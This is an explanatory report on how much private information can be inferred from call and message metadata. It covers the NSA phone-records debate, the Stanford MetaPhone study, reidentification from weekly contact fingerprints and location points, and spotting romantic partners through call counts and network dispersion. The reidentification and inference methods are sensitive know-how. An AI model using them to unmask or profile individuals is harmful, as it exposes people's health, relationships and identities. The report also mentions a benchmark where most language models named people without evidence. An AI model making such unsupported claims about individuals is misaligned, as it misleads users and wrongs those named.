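# How much private content can language models infer from communication metadata alone?

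## What is communication metadata, and how is inference from it measured?

Communication metadata is the record that a call, text, email or other message leaves behind, apart from its content, which is what the people in it said or wrote. It covers who contacted whom, when, for how long, through which service and by what route, and how large the message was. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, similarly separate the numbers, addresses, times and lengths of calls and emails from their content. The best-known kind of metadata is the call detail record, a phone company's log entry for a single call or text, which lists the two numbers, the time, the duration and often the cell tower used.

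People drew conclusions from such records long before language models could. In the 1990s, AT&T carried about 275 million calls a day, and its researchers learned to use the hour, weekday and length of calls to estimate whether a line belonged to a business or a home (Landau and Vargas Leon, *Reversing Privacy Risks*, 2023). The company wanted these estimates so it could bill correctly and catch fraud.

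Communication metadata became a public controversy in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to give its call records to the National Security Agency (NSA), the United States' electronic intelligence service. The next day, Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, replied that "this is just metadata" and that no content was involved; emptywheel's *Dianne Feinstein Discovers Its Not "Just" Metadata* (2017) collects this and similar later remarks by her. *Feinstein, Chambliss Statement on NSA Phone Records Program* (Feinstein and Chambliss, 2013), issued the same day as her remark, added that the order did not give the government any subscriber's name and that courts saw no reasonable expectation of privacy in such records.

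Two former NSA officials have made the opposite claim. Stewart Baker, once the agency's top lawyer, said that with enough metadata "you don't really need content". Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, was responding to that remark when he said in a debate at Johns Hopkins University in April 2014, "We kill people based on metadata." Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA* includes Baker's remark and the recording of Hayden. People usually leave out Hayden's next sentence, which ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) reports as "But that's not what we do with this metadata". He apparently meant the records of Americans' calls, which he said were kept in a "lockbox" under strict limits.

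The two claims conflict less than their wording suggests. Feinstein was describing what the records contain, while Hayden was describing what someone can infer from them. Records without any content may still let a reader reconstruct some of what was communicated. How much, how often and how reliably are factual questions, which a Stanford telephone study co-written by Mutchler soon examined using data from volunteers' own phones.

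### Five rows of an invented log

Suppose an analyst has this log for the phone number 555-0142.

| | Time | From | To | Type | Length or size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 08:52 | 555-0142 | 555-0110 | Phone call | 11 min |
| 2 | Mon 09:05 | 555-0142 | 555-0173 | Phone call | 34 min |
| 3 | Mon 21:47 | 555-0173 | 555-0142 | Message in an encrypted app | 2.1 MB |
| 4 | Tue 12:15 | 555-0142 | 555-0126 | Phone call | 6 min |
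| 5 | Tue 23:58 | 555-0142 | 555-0173 | Text message | 1 text |

A public directory lists 555-0110 as a cancer clinic and 555-0126 as a life insurer. It has no entry for 555-0173.

The log establishes little more than that somebody using the first phone was connected to the clinic for eleven minutes and, two minutes after hanging up, began a half-hour call to a private number. But it suggests a whole story, in which the person receives a diagnosis, calls someone close, gets a scan or letter back in the evening (2.1 megabytes is a lot for a line of text), and then asks a worried question about insurance.

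The table contains none of that story. The caller might be a patient, a patient's daughter, a nurse asking about her shifts or a technician who services the clinic's printers. The caller may have spent nine of the eleven minutes on hold. The call to the insurer could have been about a job application. The table would also have the same five rows if someone had borrowed the phone to make the calls.

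### What an analyst might want to know

An analyst can put five quite different questions to this log, and they get harder in roughly the order that follows.

The first inference is identity, such as who uses 555-0142. Reidentification means attaching a name to a record that lacks one, and for phone numbers it often takes one lookup. In *Written Testimony of Edward W. Felten* (2013), the Princeton computer scientist told the Senate that the NSA could easily match many numbers to names from public sources. This makes the official assurance that the order supplied no subscriber names much less reassuring.

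The next inference is the relationship between the users of 555-0173 and 555-0142. Felten noted that couples tend to call each other often and late in the evening, and that when the calls become less frequent, the relationship has probably ended. Three contacts in two days, one of them just before midnight, are consistent with a partner, but also with a sister or a colleague with a deadline.

A personal trait is a more lasting fact about someone, such as an illness, a religion or a gambling habit. In Felten's examples, the evidence for a trait builds up over many records. One call to a bookmaker may mean one bet, but months of such calls, mixed with calls to payday lenders, point to a gambling problem, even if no single conversation reveals it.

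Topic is what a communication was about, and substance is what the parties said in it. Communications on the same topic can differ widely in substance. For example, "The biopsy was clear" and "the doctor wants to see you on Thursday" concern the same topic and could leave identical entries in a phone log.

The order is only rough, because some numbers, unlike those of private phones, serve a single purpose that reveals what a call or text is about. A half-hour call to a sexual assault hotline reveals its topic even if the caller is unknown, though, as Felten conceded, it does not reveal the words. He also gave an example in which metadata reveals almost as much as content. Mobile customers could donate ten dollars to the American Red Cross by texting the word HAITI to 90999, so an observer who saw only the number would learn almost everything the message conveyed.

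Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at another. In *Kierston & KierstonBench*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) simulated about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, together with the records their lives would generate, and had sixteen language models answer questions from those records. All sixteen correctly named the owner of a messaging account and identified the other party to a call, but none scored a point when asked which organisations a person belonged to. Each model had one attempt at one instance of each question, so these results are not success rates.

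### Who holds the records

Phone companies have held communication metadata the longest. According to Landau and Vargas Leon, AT&T could store the details of individual calls cheaply from the 1960s, when electronic switches and reliable magnetic tape arrived, and mobile phones later added an ongoing record of location. Email and messaging providers handle the addresses, times and sizes of the messages they deliver. An internet provider handles the network addresses at both ends of a connection and can also read port numbers, which are labels inside each packet of data that often distinguish email from web browsing. Apps collect additional data, and many contain code from other firms that can send data to those firms even about people who have no account with them. Data brokers then buy, combine and resell much of this data, usually without dealing with the people it describes.

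End-to-end encryption leaves much of a message's metadata visible. It scrambles the content so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it, but the network still needs an address to deliver the message. Felten explained that anyone who intercepts an encrypted email can learn both addresses, its size and when it was sent, and that anyone who intercepts an encrypted voice call can learn who the parties are and how long it lasted. Tor, the best-known tool for hiding the endpoints, passes traffic through a chain of relays so that no single relay can identify both ends. In 2013, Felten judged the resulting delay too long for live conversation.

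Size and timing can also act as a side channel, an unintended signal that reveals protected information. Traffic analysis means working out facts about encrypted communications from their endpoints, sizes and timing.

Online, the line between content and metadata is unclear. Landau and Vargas Leon give the example of two web addresses, maps.google.com and google.com/maps, which bring a user to the same place. The first is purely an address, while the second also includes a short request to Google's server, which is closer to content. Verhelst and colleagues report a similar problem with a computer's numerical address, which is metadata to an email program but ordinary data to the router that handles it. A study of what metadata reveals therefore has to list the fields it used, or its result is hard to interpret.

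Dossier data is separate from metadata and consists of other records about a person that someone can join to it. The simulated Allentown has records from fifteen sources, and only one of them, the phone carriers, holds calls and texts. The others include banks, courts, vehicle and firearm registers, prescription records, property deeds and licence-plate cameras. A subscriber's name and billing address also count as dossier data, even though the phone company keeps them alongside the call log. The distinction matters for judging evidence, because an analyst who learns of the cancer diagnosis from a prescription file has not inferred it from the call log.

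### Giving the log to a language model

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. It processes a call log like any other text, so anyone can paste in the five rows above, ask who 555-0173 probably is, and get an answer with reasons. If an archive is too big to paste, the model works as an agent, which means it writes a database query and uses the result to choose what to look up next.

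Semenov and Dorofeev tested models in this second way. In one prompt, they gave the model a phone number, the identifier of its SIM card, the carrier and a date, and asked for a list of residents who might have that subscription, ranked from most to least likely. The model had twenty minutes and could query one source at a time. It lost points for a wrong name but not for declining to answer.

That penalty is needed because a model can write an equally fluent account of the clinic call whether the caller is a dying patient or a printer technician. Most of the sixteen models named people without evidence in the records.

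### When is an inference any good?

A model's answers are evidence of inference only if they are correct more often than prior-based guesses, which are made without seeing the person's records. For example, about 90% of people are right-handed, so a model that labels every caller in a set of call logs right-handed will be correct about 90% of the time without using the logs. One question in the Allentown test asked what kind of conversation a burst of messages belonged to. Ten of the sixteen models got full marks, although none had access to the message threads that the designers had intended as evidence. They may have worked out the answer from other records or guessed a common kind of conversation, and one question per model is too few to tell which.

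A guess from metadata depends on the base rate, which is how common a trait or topic is overall. Recall is the share of true cases that a test finds, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct. A test can have very high recall and very low precision.

In a hypothetical population of a million people, 100 have some trait. A test flags 90% of those who have it and 1% of those who do not.

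| | Have the trait | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 90%. Precision is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%, so more than 99 of every 100 flagged people do not have the trait. The test's accuracy is misleading because the trait is so rare. The test classifies 99.0% of the million people correctly, but saying that nobody has the trait would be correct for 99.99%. A flagged person is about 89 times as likely to have the trait as a person chosen at random, so the flag might help someone decide where to look next, but it is a very poor basis for believing anything about an individual.

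If 100,000 of the million people have the trait, the same test flags 90,000 people correctly and 9,000 wrongly, so its precision rises to 91%. But most of the traits that make metadata alarming are rare, which is why Verhelst and colleagues doubt that mass surveillance can pick out terrorists. Even a method that is 99.9% accurate misjudges 10,000 people in a population of ten million.

A tester can sometimes keep false accusations low even when the target is rare, by setting a stricter threshold and accepting more misses. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect the topics of encrypted chatbot conversations from packet sizes and timing, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target conversation, almost the same ratio as in the example above. For many of the chatbots, their method flagged no unrelated conversations and found between 5% and 20% of the target ones,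 so a method with low recall can still expose what some people are discussing.

An investigator can also start with fewer people. In the mid-1990s, the federal prosecutor Patrick Fitzgerald compared paper phone bills by hand to connect suspects in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. According to Landau and Vargas Leon, he could show that a man everyone agreed was a terrorist had called the defendant just before buying urea nitrate, an explosive, and that the two had been in touch again around the purchase of detonators. Fitzgerald had no recordings of the calls, but he could compare them with the purchases, which are dossier data, and he had only a handful of suspects, so a chance match was a much smaller risk than in a search of everybody's records.

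## What did the Stanford study of telephone records find?

In November 2013, five months after the Verizon order became public, Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler of Stanford University asked Americans to donate their phone records. Their Android app, MetaPhone, copied the call and text history on each volunteer's phone and information from their Facebook account. The researchers posted results online as the records came in. They published the finished study, *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016), with the Stanford computer scientist John Mitchell in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to its introduction, reprinted by barnoldlaw (2016), they aimed to test the factual assumptions behind laws that protect content much more strongly than metadata.

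More than 800 volunteers contributed records of over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information*. That is roughly 300 calls and 1,500 texts each over about six months. The researchers could guess a volunteer's city, relationship status or religion from the phone log and then check the guess against the volunteer's Facebook profile.

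Anyone in the United States with an Android phone and a Facebook account could join, which excluded iPhone owners. In the launch post, Mayer and Mutchler (2013) called phone metadata "inherently revealing" and wrote that they wanted to "rigorously prove it". This probably narrowed the group further, since people who respond to such an appeal may well worry about surveillance more than others do. The following month, Mayer and Mutchler (2013) announced in *Spy on Your Metadata* that the app would also show volunteers what their own records revealed, because so many had asked.

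### How many people are two or three hops away?

Some of the project's results concern how many people a search can reach. An NSA analyst began with a "seed" number that the agency had reasonable grounds to connect with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve the records of everyone in contact with the seed, then of everyone in contact with those people, and so on. Each step is called a hop. In 2013 the court orders allowed three hops, and a single call in the previous five years seems to have been enough to count as a hop. The limit later fell to two.

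People usually estimated the reach by multiplication. If every phone has *d* contacts, then *h* hops give access to about *d*<sup>*h*</sup> complete sets of records. If each phone has 40 contacts, three hops reach 64,000 people (40 × 40 × 40). The analyst also sees the numbers those 64,000 people called, which is how some commentators got about 2.5 million.

Mayer and Mutchler (2013), in *MetaPhone*, found that the phone network has hubs that connect strangers, whereas this method treats it as a web of friends, relatives and colleagues. More than 90% of their volunteers belonged to a single connected network, in which the average volunteer could reach over 10% of the others in two hops and over 65% in four. The researchers had expected most volunteers to be unconnected, since only one pair among the hundreds had ever called each other, but many were linked through numbers they had in common.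 T-Mobile's voicemail line alone connected 17.5% of the volunteers. The company had more than 45 million American subscribers, and any two who had checked their voicemail were two hops apart. Skype's outgoing numbers, Google's verification calls and telephone spammers had the same effect.

Measuring three hops was harder because the researchers had no records for the people their volunteers had called, so they simulated the missing connections. In each of 10,000 rounds, they picked a random volunteer as the seed. They gave each unknown number among the seed's contacts a 50% chance of standing in for another randomly chosen volunteer, then followed that volunteer's connections through the hubs. Most of the volunteers' numbers were consistently within three hops of the seed. The 50% figure was an assumption, and Mayer and Mutchler acknowledged that a sample like theirs could not support rigorous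 error bounds. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016), which summarises the finished paper, the rules until 2013 gave analysts legal authority over the phone records of most of the US population.

The most useful estimate excludes national hubs such as voicemail numbers, because an analyst looking for a terrorist's associates has little use for a list of everybody who checks voicemail. Mayer and Mutchler conceded in a footnote that NSA technicians could identify and ignore such numbers, although the court opinions did not appear to require it. With two hops and 18 months of records, this estimate came to about 25,000 people for each seed, while the multiplication method with 40 contacts gives only 1,600. Local hubs probably account for part of the gap, since the estimate still includes numbers like that of a town's busiest pharmacy, which connects thousands of residents.

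Official figures from the later two-hop program are also large. The federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reported that 14 court orders in one year brought in 434 million records on more than 19 million phone numbers, an average of about 1.4 million numbers per order. The board assumed that most of these numbers were two hops from a suspect. Because it counted numbers in the records rather than subscribers whose full logs an analyst could open, its figures do not directly test the Stanford estimate.

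### Putting names to the numbers

President Obama had defended the program by saying that there were no names in the database. Felten disputed this before the Senate and in a declaration for the American Civil Liberties Union, which was challenging the program in court. To test the point, Mayer and Mutchler drew 5,000 numbers at random from the volunteers' logs and automatically searched for them in three free directories: Yelp and Google Places, which list businesses, and Facebook. They found matches for 1,356 of the numbers, or 27.1%.

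They then searched for 100 numbers by hand on Google. In less than an hour they had names for 60, and the three directories raised the total to 73. Intelius, a cheap service that sells personal information to consumers, alone matched 74 of the same 100. With every source combined, they had names for 91. In the finished study, they found names for 82% of numbers using the combined methods.

These figures count phone numbers matched to a name, and some of the names may be wrong because people change their numbers and directories can be slow to update. Mayer and Mutchler thought the Intelius results looked patchier than the others. Still, they had almost no money, while an intelligence agency can demand the subscriber's name from the phone company.

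### Home city and partner

The researchers correctly identified the current city of 57% of the volunteers they tested, even though the phone logs had no cell tower data. They looked up the businesses each volunteer had called, found the largest geographical cluster and took its median location, assuming that people mostly call businesses near home. Guessing New York, the largest American city, for everyone would do far worse unless the volunteers were unusually concentrated there, because the city has less than 3% of the country's population.

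Romantic partners were even easier to identify. Mayer and Mutchler found that, among volunteers who had a partner, the partner's number was the most called for over 60% and the most texted for over 70%. The average volunteer had at least 60 contacts, so picking one at random would find the partner less than 2% of the time. The method only requires sorting numbers by frequency, so anyone with an itemised bill could do it without machine learning.

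It was harder to tell whether a volunteer had a partner at all. The researchers trained a classifier to predict this from the number and length of each person's calls and texts. It classified a new person using the relationship status of the five volunteers with the most similar habits. On a cautious setting, it found about six in ten of the people with partners and mislabelled relatively few single people. A less cautious setting found more than eight in ten but mislabelled one in three single people.

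How good that is depends on what share of the group has partners. If half do, the looser setting is right about 70% of the time when it labels someone as attached, compared with 50% for a guess without the records. If 70% do, it is right about 85% of the time, compared with 70%. The researchers had to duplicate some single people in the MetaPhone training data to balance it, so single people were the minority in the sample, and labeling every volunteer as attached would have been right more than half the time. The Chicago Policy Review summary gives accuracies above 50% both for relationship status and for identifying the partner. That is weak for a yes-or-no question like relationship status, though it is strong for picking the partner's number out of sixty.

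Even modest accuracy can expose something private here. Only about a quarter of the volunteers' relationship statuses were visible to strangers on Facebook.

### Clinics, gun shops and churches

Felten's declaration had described phone metadata as revealing "both at the level of individual calls and, especially, in the aggregate". Mayer and Mutchler examined individual calls first. By then they had 546 volunteers, who had been in contact with 33,688 different numbers. They identified 6,107 of these (18%) using Yelp and Google Places, then sorted the organisations by line of business. This was usually obvious from the name, and they ran a quick search when it was not.

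| Kind of organisation | Volunteers with at least one call | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Health services | 57% | 311 |
| Financial services | 40% | 218 |
| Pharmacies | 30% | 164 |
| Veterinary services | 18% | 98 |
| Legal services | 10% | 55 |
| Recruitment and job placement | 10% | 55 |
| Religious organisations | 8% | 44 |
| Firearm sales and repair | 7% | 38 |
| Political officeholders and campaigns | 4% | 22 |
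| Adult establishments | 2% | 11 |
| Marijuana dispensaries | 0.4% | 2 |

Many medical phone numbers were specific enough to sort by specialty. Dentists were the most common, appearing in the records of 18% of volunteers, followed by mental health and family services at 8% and sexual and reproductive health at 6%. Oncology and substance abuse services each appeared in the records of about 1% of volunteers, or about five people.

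The true shares are probably higher, because four-fifths of the numbers were unidentified and most volunteers supplied only a few months of calls. But the table counts contacts rather than traits. Mayer and Mutchler thought it highly probable that someone who contacts a political campaign supports the candidate. That inference is reasonable for a campaign office but much less so for an officeholder, who also gets calls from constituents who voted for somebody else. Common contacts also reveal little. More than half the volunteers had a call with a health service, so such a call hardly distinguishes anyone.

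Religion was the only trait in the table that the researchers could check against Facebook. They assumed that each person belonged to the religion whose organisations they called most, and this was right for 11 of 15 volunteers, or 73%. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 92%. The method also mislabels every atheist, since it would count an atheist who calls a church as a Christian. If most of the 15 were Christians, labelling all of them Christian might have been about as accurate. The test included only about a third of the volunteers who had contacted a religious organisation, because the others had no clear religious status on their profiles.

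### Five people's calls

For the aggregate, Mayer and Mutchler described five volunteers under the letters A to E.

Volunteer A had been in contact with several neurology practices, a specialty pharmacy, a service that manages rare conditions, and the hotline for a drug used only to treat relapsing multiple sclerosis. Volunteer B had long calls with cardiologists, a short call with a medical laboratory, calls from a pharmacy, and brief calls to a line for reporting home heart monitor readings. Volunteer C repeatedly called a shop that specialises in AR semiautomatic rifles and spoke at length with customer service at a company that makes them.

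In three weeks, D contacted a home improvement store, locksmiths, a hydroponic equipment dealer and a head shop, which sells pipes and other gear for smoking cannabis. The researchers drew no conclusion in writing, but most readers will suspect that D was growing cannabis. E had a long call with her sister early one morning. Two days later she called the local branch of Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and other reproductive health care, several times. She called briefly two weeks after that and a final time a month later. The sequence suggests an unwanted pregnancy, but she could have been calling about contraception or cancer screening, which Planned Parenthood also provides.

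Mayer and Mutchler found public information that corroborated two of the five inferences, B's heart condition and C's gun ownership. They chose not to contact A, D or E because the matters were too sensitive, so the three most private inferences remain unconfirmed. Since the evidence on B and C was public, somebody could have learned both facts without any phone records, though an investigator would have known from the calls what to look for. Stanford News hedged even these two cases, writing that B "likely" had an arrhythmia and that C "likely" owned an AR rifle.

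Volunteer A's call pattern is very hard to explain unless A or someone close to A had multiple sclerosis, but it doesn't show which of them had it. A husband who handles his wife's prescriptions and appointments would produce much the same log. Five hand-picked cases cannot show how often a condition would be attributed to the wrong person, and the study reports no precision figure for inferences about medical conditions, gun ownership or pregnancy.

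In their conclusion, quoted by Boing Boing (2016), the researchers conceded that they had relied on "a small and unrepresentative dataset". They wanted subscriber records and cell tower locations to test their inferences properly, and they described their machine learning as rudimentary. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist quoted in Stanford CIS's *Your call and text records are far more revealing than you think*, expected that millions of records and better methods would give "a far more complete picture" of people's sensitive details. He is probably right about completeness, but searching the whole country for A's pattern would also bring up some nurses and carers.

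### Association, topic or substance?

A call log directly records which phones were in contact. The Stanford researchers inferred what calls were about by identifying the other party and what that party does. This works well for single-purpose numbers, such as the drug hotline in A's log, but badly for a hospital's main switchboard.

MetaPhone collected no recordings or message texts, so the researchers could not check a guess about what anyone said. Their method could not have produced such a guess for most calls anyway, because all the trait findings in the table came from the 18% of numbers that belonged to organisations in two business directories. When two private people talked, the researchers could sometimes tell that they were a couple, but not what they talked about. The closest thing to an exception is E's call with her sister, but the log shows only its hour and length, and the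 fact that the other person was her sister must have come from another source. The call seems to be about a pregnancy only because of the calls to the clinic two days later.

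## How much do contact patterns reveal about identity, relationships and character?

The Stanford researchers learned about people's health, religion and hobbies by looking up the organisations those people had called. Without a directory, an analyst doesn't know who holds each number in a phone log, but can still see patterns such as how many contacts a person has, how evenly the person divides calls among them and which of them call each other. The analyst can also see the hours when calls are made, the gaps between them and any bursts of calls. Phone companies can share or sell records in this form, replacing each number with a random code, or pseudonym.

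The shape and rhythm of contact patterns may show whose call it was, though not what it was about. If they do, the analyst can link anything else inferred from the records to a named person.

### Recognising someone by a week of calls

Suppose an attacker has one week of a known person's phone records and wants to find that person's older records in a large pseudonymous dataset from earlier months. Comparing the codes that stand in for people's identities won't work if the phone company has changed them in between, because the same friend then has a different code in each set. Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, compared people's habits instead.

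They split the records into weeks and drew a small network for each person's week, with that person at the centre. Then they computed statistics such as the number of people called and texted, the typical time between contacts, and the share of contacts who accounted for 80% of the activity. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, condensed these statistics into a short list of numbers that works like a fingerprint.

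The training examples came in threes: one person's week, another week from the same person, and a week from somebody else. If *h*, *h*<sup>+</sup> and *h*<sup>−</sup> are the three fingerprints, the penalty for each trio is

max(0, ‖*h* − *h*<sup>+</sup>‖ − ‖*h* − *h*<sup>−</sup>‖ + λ)

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two fingerprints and λ is a fixed margin. The penalty is zero only if the two weeks from the same person are closer together than the weeks from different people, by at least that margin. After training, the attacker computes the fingerprint of the known week and picks the person in the dataset whose fingerprint is nearest.

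Creţu and colleagues tried this on 43,606 subscribers of a mobile phone company over 35 weeks. They used the first 15 weeks as the pseudonymous dataset and took the known weeks from the other 20. A random guess would be right about 0.002% of the time.

| Records the attacker has | Right person ranked first | In the top 10 | In the top 100 | Ranked first after 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contacts | 14.7% | 34.7% | 61.9% | 5.8% |
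| Contacts of contacts as well | 52.4% | 77.2% | 92.4% | 24.3% |

Data on direct contacts covers the person's own calls and texts, which an attacker could copy from the person's phone. Data on contacts of contacts also covers the calls and texts of everyone the person was in touch with, and getting it usually requires a phone company's records. Going one step beyond contacts of contacts raised the success rate only from 52.4% to 56.7%.

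The first three columns of results are for a gap of one week between the known records and the dataset. When the attack used contacts of contacts, its accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points with each additional week. Accuracy dipped noticeably in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests that the fingerprint mostly captures routine. More weeks of known records improved accuracy, and with 16 weeks the attack identified 66% of people. It also identified 87% of people in at least one of the 20 weeks, although a real attacker would not know which of the 20 answers was right.

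People who called and texted a lot were easier to find, but the length of their calls made no difference. When Creţu and colleagues ran a 2014 attack on the same task, it found only 0.3% of people. The success rate therefore depends heavily on the method, and a newer one could well do better.

### Does this still work in a larger crowd?

One objection is that picking someone out of a closed group is easy, especially if the group is small. In these tests the target was always in the dataset, so the attacker never had to decide whether the target was there at all. Percentages from groups of different sizes are also hard to compare. Creţu and colleagues ran a second test on 587 university students, using Bluetooth records of whose phones had been near each other, and identified 26.4% from direct contacts alone. That is higher than the 14.7% for phone records, but a random guess among 587 people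 is about 74 times as likely to be right as one among 43,606.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, estimated how quickly success rates fall as a group grows. They began with the simple case in which some people have identical records. If three people share a record, a guess among them is right one time in three. The success rate κ for a group of *n* people is therefore

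κ = (1/*n*) Σ 1/|*S*(*x*)|

where the sum runs over everyone in the group and |*S*(*x*)| is the number of people, including *x*, whose records match those of person *x*. A bigger crowd contains more lookalikes, so κ falls. The researchers derived a curve with two adjustable parameters from this and fitted it to results from small groups. For example, a method that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 should identify about 21% in a group of 10,000.

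When they fitted the curve to the phone results for direct contacts, the success rate dropped quickly once the group exceeded somewhere between 100 and 1,000 people. The sceptic is largely right about direct contacts, since someone with a week of a person's calls could probably not find that person in the records of a whole country. Creţu and colleagues had described the decline with group size as slow, but their data stopped at 43,606 people. The forecast for larger populations does not cover the stronger attack, which uses contacts of contacts. Even when the average success rate is low, an attacker may find someone with very unusual habits every time.

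Location records are much harder to anonymize. A call detail record that includes the cell tower shows that the phone was near that tower at a certain hour. In 2013, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues published *Unique in the crowd*, a study of 1.5 million phone users. Four such combinations of place and hour were enough to single out 95% of them, meaning that nobody else in the dataset had been at all four places at those times. An attacker could learn these places and times from geotagged posts or by seeing the person make a call.

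The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam and colleagues raised the objection about group size here too, estimating that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, showed that this estimate assumes everyone who is not unique matches exactly one other person. They then tested the method on real phone records, where two points singled out 86% of people in a sample of 200,000. From that result, El Emam's method predicts 30% for a million people, but the true figure was about 70%.

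Farzanehfar and colleagues' model predicts that four points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million. Their mathematical lower bound, which relies on fewer assumptions, is only 22% for four points but 87% for five. The result also varies by place, and *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* gives nearly 75% for four points in Shenzhen. According to *Expanding the attack surface*, the accuracy of matching people across different periods falls only slowly as the group gets larger, for both location and grocery shopping records.

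### Telling friends from relatives

The best-known result on relationships is that phone data can reveal 95% of friendships. It comes from *Inferring friendship network structure by using mobile phone data* (2009), in which Nathan Eagle, Alex Pentland and David Lazer followed 94 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for nine months. The participants' phones logged their calls and used Bluetooth to detect other participants nearby. Friends had distinctive patterns of both calls and proximity, so the result depends partly on the Bluetooth data, which a phone company's call log does not include.

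The 95% is also recall, the share of real friendships detected, and precision could be far lower. A group of 94 people has 4,371 possible pairs. If 100 pairs were friends and a method with 95% recall wrongly flagged 5% of the other pairs, it would report 95 real friendships and about 214 false ones.

Nurek, Michalski and Rizoiu (2020), in *Hawkes-modeled telecommunication patterns reveal relationship dynamics and personality traits*, tried to infer relationships from the timing of calls and texts alone. Their data came from 175 students at the University of Notre Dame, who had their phone activity logged for over two years and described their relationships in six surveys. People tend to call and text in bursts. The researchers modelled this with a Hawkes process, a formula in which each call or text makes another one more likely for a while:

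λ(*t*) = Σ κ(*t* − *t<sub>i</sub>* + *c*)<sup>−(1+θ)</sup>

Here λ(*t*) is the expected rate of calls and texts at time *t*, and the sum runs over all earlier calls and texts, at times *t<sub>i</sub>*. The number κ (unrelated to the success rate above) sets how strongly each call or text prompts more, θ sets how fast the effect fades, and *c* keeps the rate finite immediately after each one. Fitting the formula reduces years of contact between two people to three numbers. The researchers added a fourth, the average number of further calls or texts that each one sets off.

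They used these four numbers to sort 1,736 relationships into six categories, such as stable family ties and cooling friendships. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.19, compared with about 0.13 for random guessing. Timing alone also did poorly on the easier task of telling stable family ties from stable friendships, scoring about 0.60, compared with 0.49 for random guessing.

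How often people call is more informative. *Turnover in close friendships* notes that friends communicate in proportion to their emotional closeness, which helps explain why the Stanford researchers could so often identify someone's partner by counting calls. But a mobile company's records leave out face-to-face meetings, landline calls and social media, so a close friend who lives next door may hardly appear in them.

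### Finding a spouse through mutual friends

An analyst can also try to identify a person's romantic partner by looking at how the person's contacts are connected to one another. *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties* (Backstrom and Kleinberg, 2013) proposed a measure called dispersion, which is high when two people's mutual friends are poorly connected to each other. For example, a husband may know some of his wife's colleagues and some of her relatives, while the colleagues and the relatives have never met. Picking the contact who has the most mutual friends with the person, a number that network researchers call embeddedness, often identifies a colleague instead, because people who work together tend to know each other.

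For two people *u* and *v*, the definition is

disp(*u*, *v*) = Σ *d<sub>v</sub>*(*s*, *t*)

where the sum runs over every pair *s* and *t* of their mutual friends. The term *d<sub>v</sub>*(*s*, *t*) equals 1 if *s* and *t* are not friends and have no friend in common within *u*'s circle, apart from *u* and *v* themselves. Otherwise it equals 0.

Maria, an invented example, has eight friends. Ann, Bob, Carl, Dee and Eve are colleagues who all know each other. Finn and Gina are her cousins, who also know each other. The eighth is her husband, Paul, who knows Ann, Bob, Finn and Gina.

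| Friend of Maria | Mutual friends with Maria | Embeddedness | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bob, Carl, Dee, Eve, Paul | 5 | 0 |
| Bob | Ann, Carl, Dee, Eve, Paul | 5 | 0 |
| Carl, Dee or Eve | The other four colleagues | 4 | 0 |
| Finn or Gina | The other cousin, Paul | 2 | 0 |
| Paul | Ann, Bob, Finn, Gina | 4 | 4 |

Ann and Bob tie for the highest embeddedness. Paul has the highest dispersion because four pairs of the friends he shares with Maria (Ann and Finn, Ann and Gina, Bob and Finn, Bob and Gina) are connected only through the couple. Ann's dispersion is zero because, although Paul does not know Carl, Dee or Eve, Bob links him to all three.

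Backstrom, who worked at Facebook, and Kleinberg, of Cornell University, tested the measure on about 1.3 million Facebook users who had named a partner on their profiles. All were at least 20 years old and had between 50 and 2,000 friends. They hid the partner's identity and checked how often each method ranked the right friend first. Ranking friends by dispersion divided by embeddedness put the partner first for 48% of users. A refined version, which gives extra weight to mutual friends who have high dispersion, did slightly better.

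| Users | Most mutual friends | Refined dispersion | Most profile views |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.7% | 50.6% | 30.1% |
| Married | 32.1% | 60.7% | 21.0% |
| In a relationship | 13.2% | 34.4% | 44.1% |

A random guess at a user's partner would be right at most 2% of the time. For married users, the top-ranked friend was the spouse or another relative in about 76% of cases. Profile views, which are closer to communication metadata than friend lists are, worked better for couples who were not yet married. Backstrom and Kleinberg found that people in new relationships look at each other's profiles a lot, whereas a couple's social circles take time to merge. Combining 48 measures of network structure with 72 of interaction, including messages and shared photos, identified the partner 70.5% of the time.

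The measure might do worse on phone records than on Facebook friendships, because many friends of friends never phone each other. It also requires data on who a person's contacts call, which that person's own call log does not show. A phone company has that data for its own customers.

All these figures are for people known to have a partner. Backstrom and Kleinberg also tested whether they could tell who had one, using about 129,000 users. Guessing that everyone was in a relationship would have been right 59.8% of the time, and their network measures alone were right only 61.6% of the time. Age, gender, country and time on the site gave 67.9% accuracy, and adding the network measures raised this to just 68.3%. Most of that accuracy comes from the base rate, and nearly all the rest from demographics. Single people also have siblings and old friends who connect different parts of their lives,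 so high dispersion is weak evidence that someone has a partner.

### Personality

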